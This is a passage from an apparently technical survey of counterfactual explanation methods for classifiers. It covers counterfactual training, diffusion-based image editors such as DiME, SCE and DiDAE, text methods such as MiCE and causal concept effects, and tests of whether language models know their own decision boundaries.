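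Validity fell sharply on the income and credit card default datasets. The implausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so they exclude about three in ten attempts on these datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues expected validity to fall because the training removes easy, unrealistic ways of flipping the decision. They argue that a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals.

They also trained networks with only part of the objective. The comparison with real examples accounted for most of the gain in plausibility, and the adversarial examples increased that gain on the income data and MNIST. Conventional accuracy hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

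Protecting fixed features had mixed results. On the credit card default data, the network's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. On Give Me Some Credit, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, even though people in that dataset needed much smaller changes to get a different decision when their age stayed fixed. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the data don't meet the assumptions of their proof.

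When the researchers used REVISE instead of ECCCo to generate counterfactuals during training, the gains were smaller and implausibility was more likely to rise. This fits their objection that if REVISE's decoder has already made a counterfactual realistic, the network learns little about its mistakes from comparing that counterfactual with a real example.

Counterfactual training also works when it is used only in the second half of training, so a lender could probably apply it to an existing network. But the retrained network is a different classifier, and its counterfactuals don't explain why the old one refused an applicant.

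## Image classifiers: fidelity tested with a second classifier

Counterfactual training gets better explanations by changing the classifier, but most researchers who explain image classifiers leave the classifier unchanged and use a generative model to keep the search among realistic images. A realistic image can still mislead if it flips the decision through a peculiarity of one network. To test for this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues trained a second classifier to imitate the first and checked how many flips it reproduced (*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, 2025).

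### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient

Gradient search over pixels tends to produce adversarial examples, because changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. A colour photograph of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. If each number is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the score responds to each at a rate of 0.1, shifting every number by 0.001 in the right direction changes the score by almost 5. The same search does produce meaningful changes for classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, but these classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones.

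A diffusion model offers a way around this. It is a generative model that learns to remove noise. If *x* is an image, its noisy version after *t* steps is

*z*ₜ = √αₜ·*x* + √(1 − αₜ)·ε,

where ε is random noise and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows. A network learns to undo this one step at a time. To edit a photograph, one can add enough noise to drown the details but not the layout, and then let the network denoise it. The network fills in realistic details, and the classifier's gradient can influence which ones.

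Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the first method of this kind, DiME. An ordinary classifier has never seen noisy images, so its gradient on them is a poor guide. DiME therefore shows it a clean image at every step:

1. Add noise to the original, up to step 60 of 200.
2. Denoise the current noisy image completely to get a clean one. At the very start, use the original.
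3. Compute a loss *L* on the clean image, which is high if the classifier doesn't give it the target class or if it looks different from the original.
4. Take one denoising step from the noisy image, shifted against the gradient of *L*, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.
5. If the decision hasn't flipped, give the classifier more weight and start again.

DiME denoises repeatedly, so one counterfactual takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model. On photographs of faces, it flipped 97.6% of decisions about whether the person was smiling and 98.9% about whether they were young. In a smaller test, the flip rate fell from 97.9% to 19.7% when the classifier judged the noisy images directly. ACE, which the same group published in 2023, adds noise to the current counterfactual and removes it again at each step, which filters out gradient directions that don't correspond to realistic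 changes. At the end, ACE restores the original pixels wherever it can.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) explains classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes and a broader domain than faces. Even with a diffusion model, following the gradient of an ordinary classifier barely altered the pictures, yet one classifier became 99% confident that a ladybird was a weevil. The paper's method, DVCE, therefore takes a gradient from a second classifier that is robust to attacks. If this gradient is more than 30° away from that of the classifier being explained, DVCE rotates it until the angle is 30°, so a small step in the resulting direction still raises the explained classifier's score.

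The edits became much clearer, but it is uncertain which classifier they explain. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the explained classifier's gradient and the robust classifier's gradient while DVCE edited 100 images. The angle exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the robust classifier was influencing almost every step. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the robust classifier supplied meaningful directions even when the explained classifier was random. Altmeyer and colleagues made a similar objection to REVISE, whose realism came from its decoder. More recent work such as *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the explained classifier's gradients to confine the edit to part of the image.

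### Realistic flips that exploit a quirk

Bender and colleagues take three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explanations from expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program, and adapt them to image counterfactuals. Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the model really does. Understandability means that only a few meaningful features change. Sufficiency means that the user learns enough to act, which usually takes several different counterfactuals. Dasgupta and colleagues use the word "sufficiency" for an unrelated probability.

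For fidelity, they require a plausible change to which the classifier responds strongly. DiME and ACE address only plausibility, by restricting the search to realistic images, and accept any such image that flips the decision. But even among realistic images, a classifier's score has small irregularities, and a search for small changes can easily end in one. For example, a classifier might predict hair colour almost entirely from the hair, but in one photograph a slightly different wall might tip the decision. The edited photograph would be realistic and the flip would be genuine, but the user would wrongly conclude that the classifier generally relies on walls.

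Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, also warn that searches inside a generative model can produce adversarial changes when distance is measured badly. They measure distance using vision models that resist attacks, while Bender and colleagues smooth the classifier.

They also object to judging counterfactuals by image quality. If a classifier relies on the background, a crude picture that reveals this is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. They don't think the smallest change is always best, either. For a face on the borderline between smiling and serious, they would rather see a clear change to the mouth than faint changes to unrelated pixels.

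### How SCE searches

Their algorithm is called SCE, for Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. It works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The training data include adversarial examples and blends of two images, and the network is built from smoother units than usual. Its score therefore has fewer small bumps.
2. Start from the original image. Add noise, denoise with a diffusion model, and run the surrogate on the result.
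3. Follow the surrogate's gradient back through the denoising, and change the image a little in the direction that favours the target class.
4. Block any change that an earlier counterfactual for the same image has already used.
5. Restore the original pixels in regions that don't need to change.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the original classifier changes its decision.

SCE then starts again from the original image to look for a different counterfactual. In the experiments, it usually found only one or two per image.

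The surrogate sets the direction of the search, but the original classifier's output determines when it stops, so every counterfactual that SCE completes is valid. Like DVCE, SCE uses gradients from a second network, but SCE's second network learned from the classifier being explained, so it is less likely to introduce features that the classifier ignores. However, SCE will tend to miss any real behaviour that the smoothing removes.

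### Three conditions and a proxy

A follow-up by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, states the idea of fidelity more exactly. Let *w* be the direction at right angles to the decision boundary near the original image *x*. A counterfactual *x′* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *x′* is a realistic image.
- All realistic images within a small radius of *x′* also get the new class.
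- The change from *x* to *x′* runs along *w*, so that |cos(*x* − *x′*, *w*)| is close to 1.

The loan classifier shows how much this differs from looking for the nearest counterfactual. For the applicant with an income of $20,000 and no savings, the closest part of the boundary is the line at an income of $30,000, so *w* points along the income axis. The nearest counterfactual, an income of exactly $30,000, fails the second condition because the lender would refuse her if she earned a dollar less. A nearest counterfactual on continuous data always fails this condition because it lies on the boundary. An income of $32,000 passes for any radius under $2,000. Savings of $17,000 would also get her the loan, but that change fails the third condition because it is at right angles to *w*. The follow-up paper does call for such alternatives, but it lists them under sufficiency.

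Nobody can check these conditions directly for photographs, because the set of realistic images is unknown and has too many dimensions. Bender and colleagues therefore measure a proxy. They train another network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and run it on every counterfactual that flipped the original classifier. The *non-adversarial rate* is

flips that the second classifier reproduces / all flips of the original classifier.

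Suppose a method tries to explain 100 decisions and flips 90 of them. If the second classifier also changes its decision on 72 of those 90, the non-adversarial rate is 72/90 = 0.8, with the ten failures excluded. The follow-up paper adds a stricter measure, the *non-adversarial flip rate*, which divides by all 100 attempts and gives 0.72.

The reasoning is that a quirk of one set of weights is unlikely to reappear in a network with different weights. Using a second classifier mainly tests the second condition, that the new class is stable around the counterfactual.

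### Results on faces, squares and tissue samples

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. Two tasks use ordinary face photographs, and the other three have a misleading cue built in. In one, a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph is correlated with smiling. In another, the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness usually matches it in the training data. In the last, all the cancerous tissue samples come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. Each table cell gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate.

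| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99%, 98% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 78% | 81%, 93% |
| Blond hair | 51%, 80% | 92%, 64% | 75%, 52% | 91%, 98% |
| Smiling, with tag | 34%, 56% | 89%, 12% | 58%, 15% | 94%, 100% |
| Smiling, with tag (second type of network) | 59%, 55% | 90%, 16% | 75%, 11% | 67%, 64% |
| Squares | 3%, 100% | 32%, 28% | 24%, 37% | 100%, 96% |
| Tissue samples | 57%, 29% | 93%, 45% | 78%, 60% | 53%, 100% |

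The two figures have to be read together, because ACE's perfect score on the squares covers only 3.4% of the images. Bender and colleagues say that SCE has the highest non-adversarial rate on five of the six tasks, which is true only if ACE's score on the squares is left out. Combined, the two figures give the share of all images for which a method produced a flip that the second classifier reproduced. By this measure, SCE was the weakest method on the plain smiling task, with 75% against 97% for ACE. It was the best on the five other tasks, most clearly on the squares and on the first task with a tag.

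The test favors SCE, however, because SCE searches with the gradient of a network trained to imitate the classifier, and the test uses another such network. Flips found on one imitation should carry over to another more easily than flips found on the original classifier.

Two other measurements are more independent. On the squares dataset, the classifier had learned to rely on the background, so a faithful counterfactual should change the background. Bender and colleagues divided how often the counterfactuals changed the background by how often the classifier relies on it. The ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME.

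The other measurement, *gain*, tests whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated teacher who knows the right answers checks each counterfactual. If only an irrelevant feature has changed, such as the copyright tag, the image is added to the training set with its original label, and the classifier is retrained. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this removes. With SCE it was 93% on the squares, 70% on the first task with a tag and 22% on the tissue samples. The best figures among the other methods were 9%, 38% and 16%.

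Bender and colleagues removed parts of SCE one at a time on the squares and found that smoothing mattered most. Without it, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%. Without the diffusion model, the flip rate fell to 49% and the non-adversarial rate to 41%.

### When a flip fails to transfer

A flip that the second classifier doesn't reproduce may still be a true explanation of the first. Suppose again that the lender's network has a small pocket of approvals that its training data don't support. A network trained to imitate it would probably miss this pocket, so a counterfactual there would lower the non-adversarial rate even though the applicant would get the loan.

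A correct flip can also fail to transfer because the two classifiers draw the decision boundary in slightly different places. Craven found that a surrogate's disagreements with the network cluster along this boundary, and the same should be true of a second classifier. If the lender approves at $30,000 and the second classifier at $30,500, a counterfactual of $30,200 is correct but doesn't transfer, while one of $35,000 does. Methods that go well past the boundary therefore score better, although their advice is less precise.

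A flip can also pass the test without being meaningful. Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that an adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would score perfectly. Their examples suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In the face photographs, SCE often flipped the decision by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like a face, yet 96.5% of these flips transferred. The earlier paper showed a counterfactual for smiling that outlined the face in black and left the smile unchanged.

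Under ECCCo's definition, by contrast, a counterfactual is faithful if it is typical of the distribution the classifier has learned, whether or not another network would classify it the same way. The non-adversarial rate is better evidence about behaviour the classifier shares with networks that imitate it than about faults specific to it.

### DiDAE: one edit instead of an iterative search

SCE needs many passes through a diffusion model for each counterfactual. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) reduces the preparation needed by using pretrained generative models. DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, goes further by replacing the gradient search with a single calculation.

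DiDAE uses a foundation model, a large network trained on very many images for general use, and keeps its weights frozen. The model turns each image into a list of numbers *z*, its representation. A diffusion model learns to turn representations back into images. DiDAE also needs a dictionary, a set of directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on in the space of representations, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as hair colour. People can supply labels for the concepts, or an algorithm can find the directions without labels. If *c*ₖ is the amount of concept *k* in an image, the edit is

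*z′* = *z* + (*c′*ₖ − *c*ₖ)·*v*ₖ,

where the new amount *c′*ₖ is the highest or lowest value of that concept in a set of validation images. The diffusion model then renders *z′*, reusing the noise that reproduces the original image, so pose and layout tend to stay the same.

To decide between the highest and the lowest value, DiDAE fits a linear surrogate to the classifier, *P*(*z*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*, where *w* now stands for the surrogate's weights. According to the surrogate, the change in concept *k* that just reaches the boundary is

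δ\* = −*P*(*z*) / (*w*ᵀ*v*ₖ).

CLEAR estimates its b-perturbations in much the same way, so δ\* can be wrong for the same reasons. DiDAE always moves to the end of the observed range, so it does not rely on δ\* for the size of the edit and does not look for the nearest counterfactual.

The table compares DiDAE with SCE. DiDAE's figures are averages over four runs, while SCE's come from four runs on the squares task but only one on each of the other tasks.

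| Task | Method | Non-adversarial rate | Non-adversarial flip rate | Gain | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | SCE | 93% | 92% | 91% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 84% | 82% | 77% | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | SCE | 97% | 97% | 23% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 83% | 59% | 36% | 14.3 |
| Tissue samples | SCE | 79% | 43% | 22% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 62% | 58% | 35% | 0.35 |

DiDAE is more than 2,000 times faster on the squares, but only about 17 times faster on the tissue samples. These figures exclude the time needed to train the diffusion model, which every method in the comparison uses. SCE has the higher non-adversarial rate on all three tasks, but Bender, Kunz and colleagues rank the methods by gain because a meaningless edit can happen to transfer without improving the classifier. This ranking puts DiDAE ahead on blond hair and, less certainly, on the tissue samples, where its gain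 varied widely between runs.

Gain measures usefulness rather than fidelity. Photographs with the person's sex changed and the correct hair label would help almost any classifier trained on biased data, whether or not the photographs explain its decisions well. The procedure limits this by keeping only images that change the classifier's prediction. DiDAE also had an advantage on the faces, because its dictionary for them consisted of two directions fitted to labels for blond hair and sex, the two features that compete in this task. Gain depends heavily on the set-up. On the squares, DiME's gain was 9% in the 2025 paper and 69% in the 2026 paper.

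DiDAE's flip rate for hair colour is lower partly because it changes one concept at a time. The classifier relied on both hair colour and sex, so after an edit to one, the other was still evidence for the original class. An edit that doesn't flip the decision can therefore correctly show that changing one feature wasn't enough.

### Rail tracks in photographs of freight cars

Most dictionaries contain far more directions than any one classifier uses. To find the relevant ones, Bender, Kunz and colleagues took a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, and a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. They fitted the linear surrogate with a penalty that sets most of its coefficients to zero, which left a short list of candidates. They then tested every candidate on every image:

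1. Does the surrogate predict that the edit crosses the boundary? If not, skip it.
2. Render the edited image and run the real classifier on it. Does the decision change?
3. Compute the representation of the edited image. Has the intended concept really moved in the intended direction?

An edit that passes all three tests is a verified flip, and the directions are ranked by their number of verified flips. A direction that changes the body of the car ranked first, and this is a proper reason for the decision. Rail tracks ranked second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the finding about tracks was new. Many of the counterfactuals for tracks showed an empty line with no car, and the classifier classified these as freight cars.

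A person then marked the tracks as irrelevant, and one round of retraining raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is the unweighted average over four groups of photographs: freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks. The improvement is too small to prove much. Before retraining, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 percentage points.

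A test with a planted shortcut is stronger evidence. Bender, Kunz and colleagues selected training photographs so that fireboats always had a water jet and lifeboats never did. The water jet came first in the ranking, and retraining raised accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%.

The same test shows why the method needs the real classifier. The surrogate predicted 444 flips for the water jet, but only 109 changed the real classifier's decision, and 92 of those passed the final check. For another direction, only four of 309 predicted flips survived. DiDAE calculates each edit directly, but finding the edits that matter still requires trying many and querying the classifier each time. The ranking also covers only concepts in the dictionary, and many of the ImageNet edits changed the whole scene instead of a single feature.

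### Molecules and other graphs

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, August 2026) applied the same fidelity test to classifiers of graphs, such as molecules made up of atoms and bonds. Its diffusion model adds noise by randomly swapping types of atoms and bonds. The method, GDCE-I, records the random choices that reproduce the original molecule, then replays them with a different target class, so an atom or bond changes only where the new target outweighs the recorded choice. It replays longer and longer stretches of the process until the classifier's decision flips. For a classifier that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, GDCE-I had a flip rate of 97%, and a second classifier reproduced 91% of the flips (the non-adversarial rate). It flipped the decision for 115 of 116 molecules with a chemical group known to cause mutations, and 93% of those counterfactuals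 altered that group. Steering harder towards the target class raised the flip rate from 74% to nearly 100%, but lowered the non-adversarial rate from 94% to below 90%. A method that rarely flips decisions can also have a high non-adversarial rate. On another set of molecules, a competing method had a rate of 100% but flipped only 29% of the decisions.

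## Text classifiers: fidelity as getting the order of causes right

Gradient search can change a pixel or an income by any small amount, but words don't vary continuously, so a method for texts has to replace, add or delete whole words. There are too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a review of 230 words has about 11.5 million variants that differ in one word and about 66 trillion that differ in two. Most of these are ungrammatical or meaningless, and a changed prediction on such a text may only show how the classifier handles nonsense.

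Counting changed words is also a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Concepts are hard to separate too, since a reviewer who disliked the food would probably also complain about the price. Researchers therefore use language models to make the edits. Some still look for a small edit that flips the decision, while others estimate how strongly each concept affects the classifier.

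### MiCE and Polyjuice

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, train an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text. MiCE works as follows:

1. Use the classifier's gradient to find the most influential words in each training text, and mask between 20% and 55% of the text, starting with those words.
2. Train the editor to restore the masked words, given the rest of the text and its label.
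3. For the text to be explained, mask influential words again, but give the editor the target label. Sample 15 ways of filling the gaps and run the classifier on each.
4. Use binary search to look for the smallest share of masked words that produces a flip. If nothing flips, continue from the three most promising edits, for at most three rounds.

MiCE flipped the classifier's decision on 100% of film reviews, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92% to 95% of multiple-choice questions about a passage. The edits changed about 17% to 19% of the words in the reviews and a third of the words in the passages. When Ross and colleagues left labels out of both the editor's training and the editing itself, the edits to film reviews were twice as large.

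They also compared MiCE's edits with people's edits on 76 film reviews. The edits were of similar size, 18% of the words for MiCE and 15% for people, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This is not necessarily a fault, because people were changing the meaning of the review, while MiCE searches for any edit that changes the classifier's decision. In one review, MiCE replaced the rating 7/10 with 4/10, and the classifier then classified the review as negative although the text was still full of praise. Numerical ratings were also among the most over-represented words in 902 small edits, so the classifier evidently relied on them.

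MiCE takes about 15 seconds per review and doesn't guarantee the smallest edit, so some of the changed words may be unnecessary. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) adapted MiCE's editor to insert words, and they note that the cause of a flipped decision can be unclear. In one of their examples, changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" flips the decision. The classifier may be responding to the colour, or the new word may have shifted its attention to another part of the sentence. They expect such shifts to be rare but did not test this.

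*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates variants of a sentence without using the classifier. It uses the language model GPT-2, trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can add a code for the type of change, such as "negation" or "delete", and mark where it should occur. Polyjuice writes several variants and discards those to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of the rest to be fluent. Polyjuice has no flip rate comparable to MiCE's because, by design, it keeps variants that leave the classifier's decision unchanged.

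To explain a decision, Wu and colleagues show the variants on which the classifier's behavior most clearly contradicts the importance scores from SHAP. For example, one classifier labeled two questions about helping a friend with depression as duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" little weight, but changing it to "woman" in one question flipped the decision. Even after seeing SHAP's scores and trying their own edits, thirteen graduate students mispredicted the classifier's response to 45% of these variants, hardly better than guessing. The students therefore learned something new from the variants, though Wu and colleagues had selected them to be surprising.

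The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Polyjuice writes its variants without using the classifier, which only filters them afterwards. Filtering cannot find a variant that would expose a fault if Polyjuice never writes it. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs example counterfactuals for training, and that many tasks have none. Wu and colleagues intended Polyjuice to serve many tasks, but they suspect that it lacks the domain knowledge to find the changes that matter.

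### Changing one concept and holding the others fixed

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, start from a concept instead of a target class. Take the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." They ask a language model to make the service positive and keep the food, ambience and noise as they are. The result might be "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." They run the classifier on both texts and estimate the concept's causal effect as

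effect = *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the original, *x̃* is the rewritten text and *f* gives the classifier's probabilities for one to five stars. The average over many texts estimates the *causal concept effect*, or CaCE. The language model needs no access to the classifier, so the same rewritten texts can explain any number of classifiers.

Someone must first decide which concepts to hold fixed, using a causal graph that shows which concepts influence others. In Gat and colleagues' graph for restaurant reviews, none of the four aspects influences another, so when one changes, the other three stay fixed. In their medical example, a patient describes a cough and a sore throat, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. Changing the cough while holding the sore throat fixed gives the cough's direct effect on the diagnosis, and letting the sore throat change as well gives the total effect.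 When the researchers told GPT-4 that a weaker cough could affect the throat, one rewritten text described a milder sore throat, but another barely changed it.

They define fidelity by *order-faithfulness*. Let *S*(*C*) be the average score that an explanation method gives to a change *C*, such as making the service positive. The method is order-faithful if, for two changes *C*₁ and *C*₂,

*S*(*C*₁) > *S*(*C*₂) exactly when CaCE(*C*₁) > CaCE(*C*₂).

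Gat and colleagues consider it necessary for fidelity that the scores rank causes in the right order, even if the scores are the wrong size. Someone checking a hiring model, for instance, needs to know whether gender affects it more than experience does.

A method that only compares existing texts can rank causes in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier adds 2 stars for good food and 0.5 stars for a quiet room, and gives no weight to service. Suppose also that the food is good in 90% of reviews that praise the service and in 20% of those that criticise it. The classifier's average ratings for these two groups then differ by 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4 stars. If noise is unrelated to the other aspects, comparing reviews of quiet and noisy rooms gives the correct difference of 0.5 stars. Service therefore ranks above noise, although it has no effect on the rating. Rewriting only what a review says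 about the service would leave the rating unchanged, which correctly places service below noise.

Gat and colleagues prove that any non-causal method can rank two concepts in the wrong order. By a non-causal method they mean any function of existing texts, the classifier's outputs for them and the value of the concept under study. They begin with a case in which the method ranks two concepts correctly, and construct another with the same data but the opposite true order. To do this, they add a hidden cause that is present exactly when the first concept has its original value. They also add two terms to the classifier's output, one for that value and one for the hidden cause, which cancel in all existing data. The method's inputs are therefore unchanged, and it gives the same ranking. But an intervention changes the concept without changing the hidden cause, so the terms no longer cancel.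 With the signs as printed, this increases the effect that was already larger, so the true order stays the same. Swapping the two signs reverses the order and repairs the proof.

This result doesn't cover LIME, which queries the classifier on altered texts instead of relying on existing ones. Gat and colleagues also prove that their own approach is always order-faithful, but they assume that the effects of errors in the rewritten texts on the classifier's output average out to zero. Under this assumption, the estimated effects are correct on average, which directly implies the right order.

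### Matching instead of rewriting

Querying a large language model for every explanation is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also developed a method that picks a substitute from existing reviews. To estimate the effect of better service, it searches reviews that describe good service for the one most similar to the original in other respects, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two.

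The method measures similarity with a network that turns each review into a list of numbers. During training, the network learns to place a review close to ChatGPT's correct rewrites of it and to real reviews that agree on the other three aspects. It also learns to keep the review away from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect and from reviews that differ on the other aspects. The method uses ChatGPT only for this training, so explaining 100 reviews takes 0.27 seconds, compared with about 250 seconds for rewriting them with ChatGPT.

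### The test on CEBaB

Testing these estimates requires trustworthy counterfactuals. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected them from crowd workers for *CEBaB*. The workers edited 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews, making one aspect positive, negative or absent in each edit. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value. Five workers also gave each text a star rating.

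The table shows how many stars a rating gained on average when an aspect changed from negative to positive. BERT is a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the ratings.

| Aspect | Gain in readers' rating | Gain in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's predictions change more than the readers' ratings when service or ambience changes, but both rank the four changes in the same order. An explanation based only on the assumption that BERT ranks the changes as people do would therefore get the order right without querying the model. Order-faithfulness is a more demanding test when the classifier has learned something unexpected.

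For individual reviews, Abraham and colleagues compare the estimated effect with the effect of the human edit. Each effect is a list of five changes in probability, one for each star rating. One measure is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, another compares only their directions, and a third compares only their sizes. Suppose the human edit moves a probability of 0.6 from four stars to five, and a method estimates that only 0.3 moves. The direction error is zero, but the other two errors are 0.42.

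Abraham and colleagues found that a simple baseline beat most of the established explanation methods. The baseline picks another review at random from those that appear to have the desired value for the changed aspect and the same values for the other aspects. Gat and colleagues kept this baseline and tested their own methods on five classifiers, including two versions of the language model Llama 2. Each number below averages the three errors over these classifiers and 24 changes; lower is better.

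| Method | One rewritten or matched text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Baseline from Abraham and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting has about half the error of the baseline. T5 does slightly better than ChatGPT, a much larger model. But T5 was trained on edits from CEBaB, and some of the workers who wrote them may also have written the test edits, so part of its lead could come from imitating their style.

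Matching depends heavily on which reviews are available. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the network's error fell to 0.09, so it can select a good counterfactual when one exists. The ordinary pool had only about 730 reviews and rarely contained a close substitute. Averaging over ten matches helped every method, but with learned matching the benefit disappeared by about 100 matches, because later matches were less similar to the original.

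None of these figures measures whether the effects are in the right order. If the true effects of two changes are 0.50 and 0.45, estimates of 0.45 and 0.50 are each off by only 0.05 but reverse the order. Estimates of 1.0 and 0.9 preserve it despite much larger errors. *LIBERTy* (2026) therefore reports a score for order-faithfulness alongside the error in the effects. For two concept changes, it checks whether the difference between the estimated effects has the same sign as the difference between the reference effects. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks language models' explanations of their own answers by comparing each concept's effect with how often the explanations mention it.

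### When the rewritten text changes too much

The proof of order-faithfulness fails if the language model makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose better service truly adds 0.5 stars to a classifier's rating and better ambience adds 0.4. If the language model tends to add praise for the food when it improves the ambience, that praise might raise the rating by another 0.2. The estimates would then be 0.5 for service and 0.6 for ambience, which puts them in the wrong order. Averaging over ten rewritten texts reduces random errors but not this one.

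ChatGPT sometimes changed the wrong aspect, so Gat and colleagues used classifiers for the four aspects to remove such texts before training the matching network. Without this filter, the network more often chose faulty rewrites over valid matches when both were in the pool. The filter can only detect changes to those four aspects, so it would miss a change in length or tone.

Human edits have the same weakness. Many of the CEBaB workers rewrote a large part of the review, and the labels confirm only that the four aspects came out as intended. Two people could write different but equally good counterfactuals, and the classifier might respond differently to each, so even a perfect rewriting model would have some error on CEBaB.

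A harder test used classifiers that predict a writer's stance from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. The counterfactuals changed who seemed to have written the tweet, for example a farmer or a teenager. For the classifier on which these changes had stronger effects, ChatGPT's direction error was 0.65 with one rewritten text, not much better than the 0.77 for a random tweet. On restaurant reviews, the error was 0.26 to 0.35 for ChatGPT and 0.54 to 0.64 for a random review. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals for the tweets, so patterns that both models introduce would not count as errors. Gat and colleagues still found that rewriting beat matching overall, but they call for harder benchmarks that show where language models fail.

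### Order and the decision boundary

Ranking the causes correctly doesn't show where the decision changes. Suppose a website recommends restaurants with a predicted rating of at least 4, and the classifier predicts 2.3 from one review. Better food would add 1.2 stars and better service 0.9, so the restaurant needs both to be recommended. An explanation that doubled the two effects would still be order-faithful, but it would imply that either improvement alone would be enough. Running the classifier on the review rewritten to describe good service would expose the mistake, but it checks only one large step, from bad service to good, and can't locate the nearest counterfactual.

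The ranking also covers only the concepts someone thought to include. If a classifier relied on a score such as "7/10" at the end of a review, a correct ranking of food, service, ambience and noise would omit it. MiCE found this kind of shortcut in film reviews because it can change any word in the text.

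## Language models asked for their own counterfactuals

When the classifier is a language model, a user can ask it for a counterfactual instead of searching for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. MiCE and the other methods for text use a second model to write the edits. Here the same model makes the prediction and proposes the change, so its reply is a guess about its own behaviour.

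A language model's guess about what would change its decision is easy to check. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced a test in which the model classifies an input, edits it so that the decision should change, and then classifies the edited version. The last step must take place in a new conversation, because seeing its earlier answer may influence the model. The results depended heavily on the model and the task, so the paper argues against trusting such explanations in general. It adds that free-form explanations, which can't be checked this way, deserve no more trust.

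### Tables small enough to query completely

This test shows whether a counterfactual is valid, but not whether a nearer one exists. Mayne and colleagues therefore built three tables so small that they could query a model on every possible input:

| Table | Question for the model | Features and number of values | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000? | age (80), education (24) | 1,920 |
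| House prices | Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? | area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | age (11), sex (2), blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

The researchers turned each row into a short text and recorded the model's answer. The answers show exactly where the model's decision changes, so the researchers could look up the nearest counterfactual for any row. Like other measures of fidelity, this one doesn't depend on whether the model is right about real incomes or house prices.

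For every row, they then asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the opposite. One version of the request stopped there. The other asked for the smallest possible change, one that would "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to measure it. The measure was Gower's distance, which for these tables is

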